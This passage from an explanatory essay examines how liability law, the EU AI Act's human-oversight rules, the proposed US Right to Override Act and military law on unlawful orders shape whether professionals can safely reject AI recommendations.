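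A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another test whenever the AI raises an alarm, even if she is fairly sure the alarm is false. If it is false, the patient has an unnecessary test. Information about the AI's errors also changed the verdicts. Among participants told how often the AI was wrong when it called a scan clear, only 34.0% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 56.4% in the lung-cancer case.

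An employer's choice of workflow can also affect a physician's liability. According to Penn State, an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 found that mock jurors' view of a physician's liability depended on how AI fitted into the workflow. A radiologist may have no say in this choice, even though she has to defend the result.

Mock jurors read a short description, whereas real ones hear witnesses, see evidence and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also end without a jury's verdict. But a doctor's estimate of her legal risk can influence her even if it is inaccurate. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to affect hospitals and developers as well as physicians who use the software. Making hospitals and developers pay for faults they could have prevented would give them a reason to provide physicians with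 better information and more time.

### Blame for failures of the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the person closest to the machine, even when that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

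One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room went out as if it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to take over, and long hours of automated flight had left them poorly practised for that situation.

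Elish's argument is based on a few well-known accidents, so it does not show how often operators are blamed for failures they had little control over. Operators also make real mistakes, and someone who could never be blamed might pay less attention. The argument is strongest where the operator lacked the information or time to do better, as with the Cigna doctors who signed denials without opening a file.

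Her account also suggests why an employer might keep a person in the process without making refusal easy. The employer can blame the person who approved a recommendation if it causes harm, but loses money or time whenever that person refuses one.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

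For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This does not apply in policing, migration and border control where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes software that helps public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, also gives starting dates in 2027 or 2028. The later date, August 2028, is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

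The delay gives companies and regulators more time to prepare, but hospitals and agencies are already using such systems. The act also does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not help the officer. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but does not clearly cover a private insurer's decision to stop paying for a stay.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the implementer the ability to override a recommendation, but no right to an answer from a superior. It also does not expressly forbid employers from penalising her for overriding often. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the act, but an ordinary disagreement about one patient would usually not involve a breach.

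### A right to override in the US

The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, deals directly with punishment. It would require employers to let health professionals promptly override an AI output when they judge this appropriate for the patient. According to MeriTalk, Markey described nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission.

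The bill would protect bedside nurses and doctors as well as people whom a health insurer employs to decide on coverage, which would include the claims reviewer. Employers could not dismiss them, give them worse shifts or write them a poor evaluation for an override that followed the policy. Retaliation could cost an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and ten times as much for repeated violations.

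Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would meet every quarter, giving staff a place to report repeated errors. It could recommend changes, which the employer would have to review but could decline to adopt.

The naviHealth case managers could have used such a law to challenge discipline for missing a target based on the software's prediction. It would have helped Debby Day less, because her problem at Cigna was a speed target for reviewing denials that nurses had prepared, and an employer could keep such a target without punishing anyone for an override. The bill also sets no deadline for answering an objection.

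The bill's protection depends on the professional's judgement at the time, not on whether the override turns out to be right. This is reasonable because nobody can know the outcome in advance, but it also protects people who regularly override sound recommendations for bad reasons. The bill would forbid employers to share data on individuals' overrides, except to inform patients or for legal proceedings. That would make it harder to single people out for punishment, but it could also make it harder to find out who overrides well and teach the others. Employers could still review how the software performs.

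The bill had not become law as of December 2026. The Senate referred it to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), lists no later step. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Some states have set their own rules. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary and forbids insurers to let AI deny care on that ground. The insurer must have a qualified person consider the patient's circumstances, but the law does not protect that person from a manager who wants a different decision.

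### Unlawful orders

Soldiers have the oldest legal duty to refuse, but it covers only a few of the orders they may doubt. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own risk. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can use the order as a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court similarly excuses a subordinate for a war crime only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the treaty, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

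These rules protect civilians from the most obvious crimes and protect soldiers from punishment for refusing to commit them. They offer much less protection when a subordinate has serious doubts but isn't certain, such as when there is a 25% chance that families have moved into a building that the file lists as a command post.

If the officer refuses an order to strike that building and a military judge later finds the order lawful, his honest doubt will generally not excuse him. In terms of the threshold rule, the heavy penalty for a mistaken refusal discourages him from refusing unless he is almost sure the order is unlawful. The law is strict because units often have to act on orders they cannot check, and a soldier who wrongly refuses to fire on a rocket crew may leave others to be killed.

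However, if the officer's job is to approve or reject proposed targets, he can reject a software recommendation without disobeying an order. The law on unlawful orders becomes relevant only if a commander then orders him to continue. Before that, he can ask for a new image or legal advice, which carries far less legal risk than a refusal. The duty to take feasible precautions also gives him a legal argument for asking.

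US service members can seek advice outside their chain of command. The GI Rights Hotline, run by a network of non-profit groups, answers questions about military rules and discharge. The National Institute of Military Justice, an organisation of military-law experts, set up the Orders Project to put service members in touch with independent lawyers for advice on whether an order is lawful.

Such lines give a worried soldier someone to talk to who does not write his evaluation. They are most useful when a deployment or operation is days or weeks away. An officer with a few minutes to decide has no time to find a lawyer, and he is not allowed to describe a classified target to an outsider without clearance. A military lawyer on duty can advise the commander at once, but usually has only the same file to work from.
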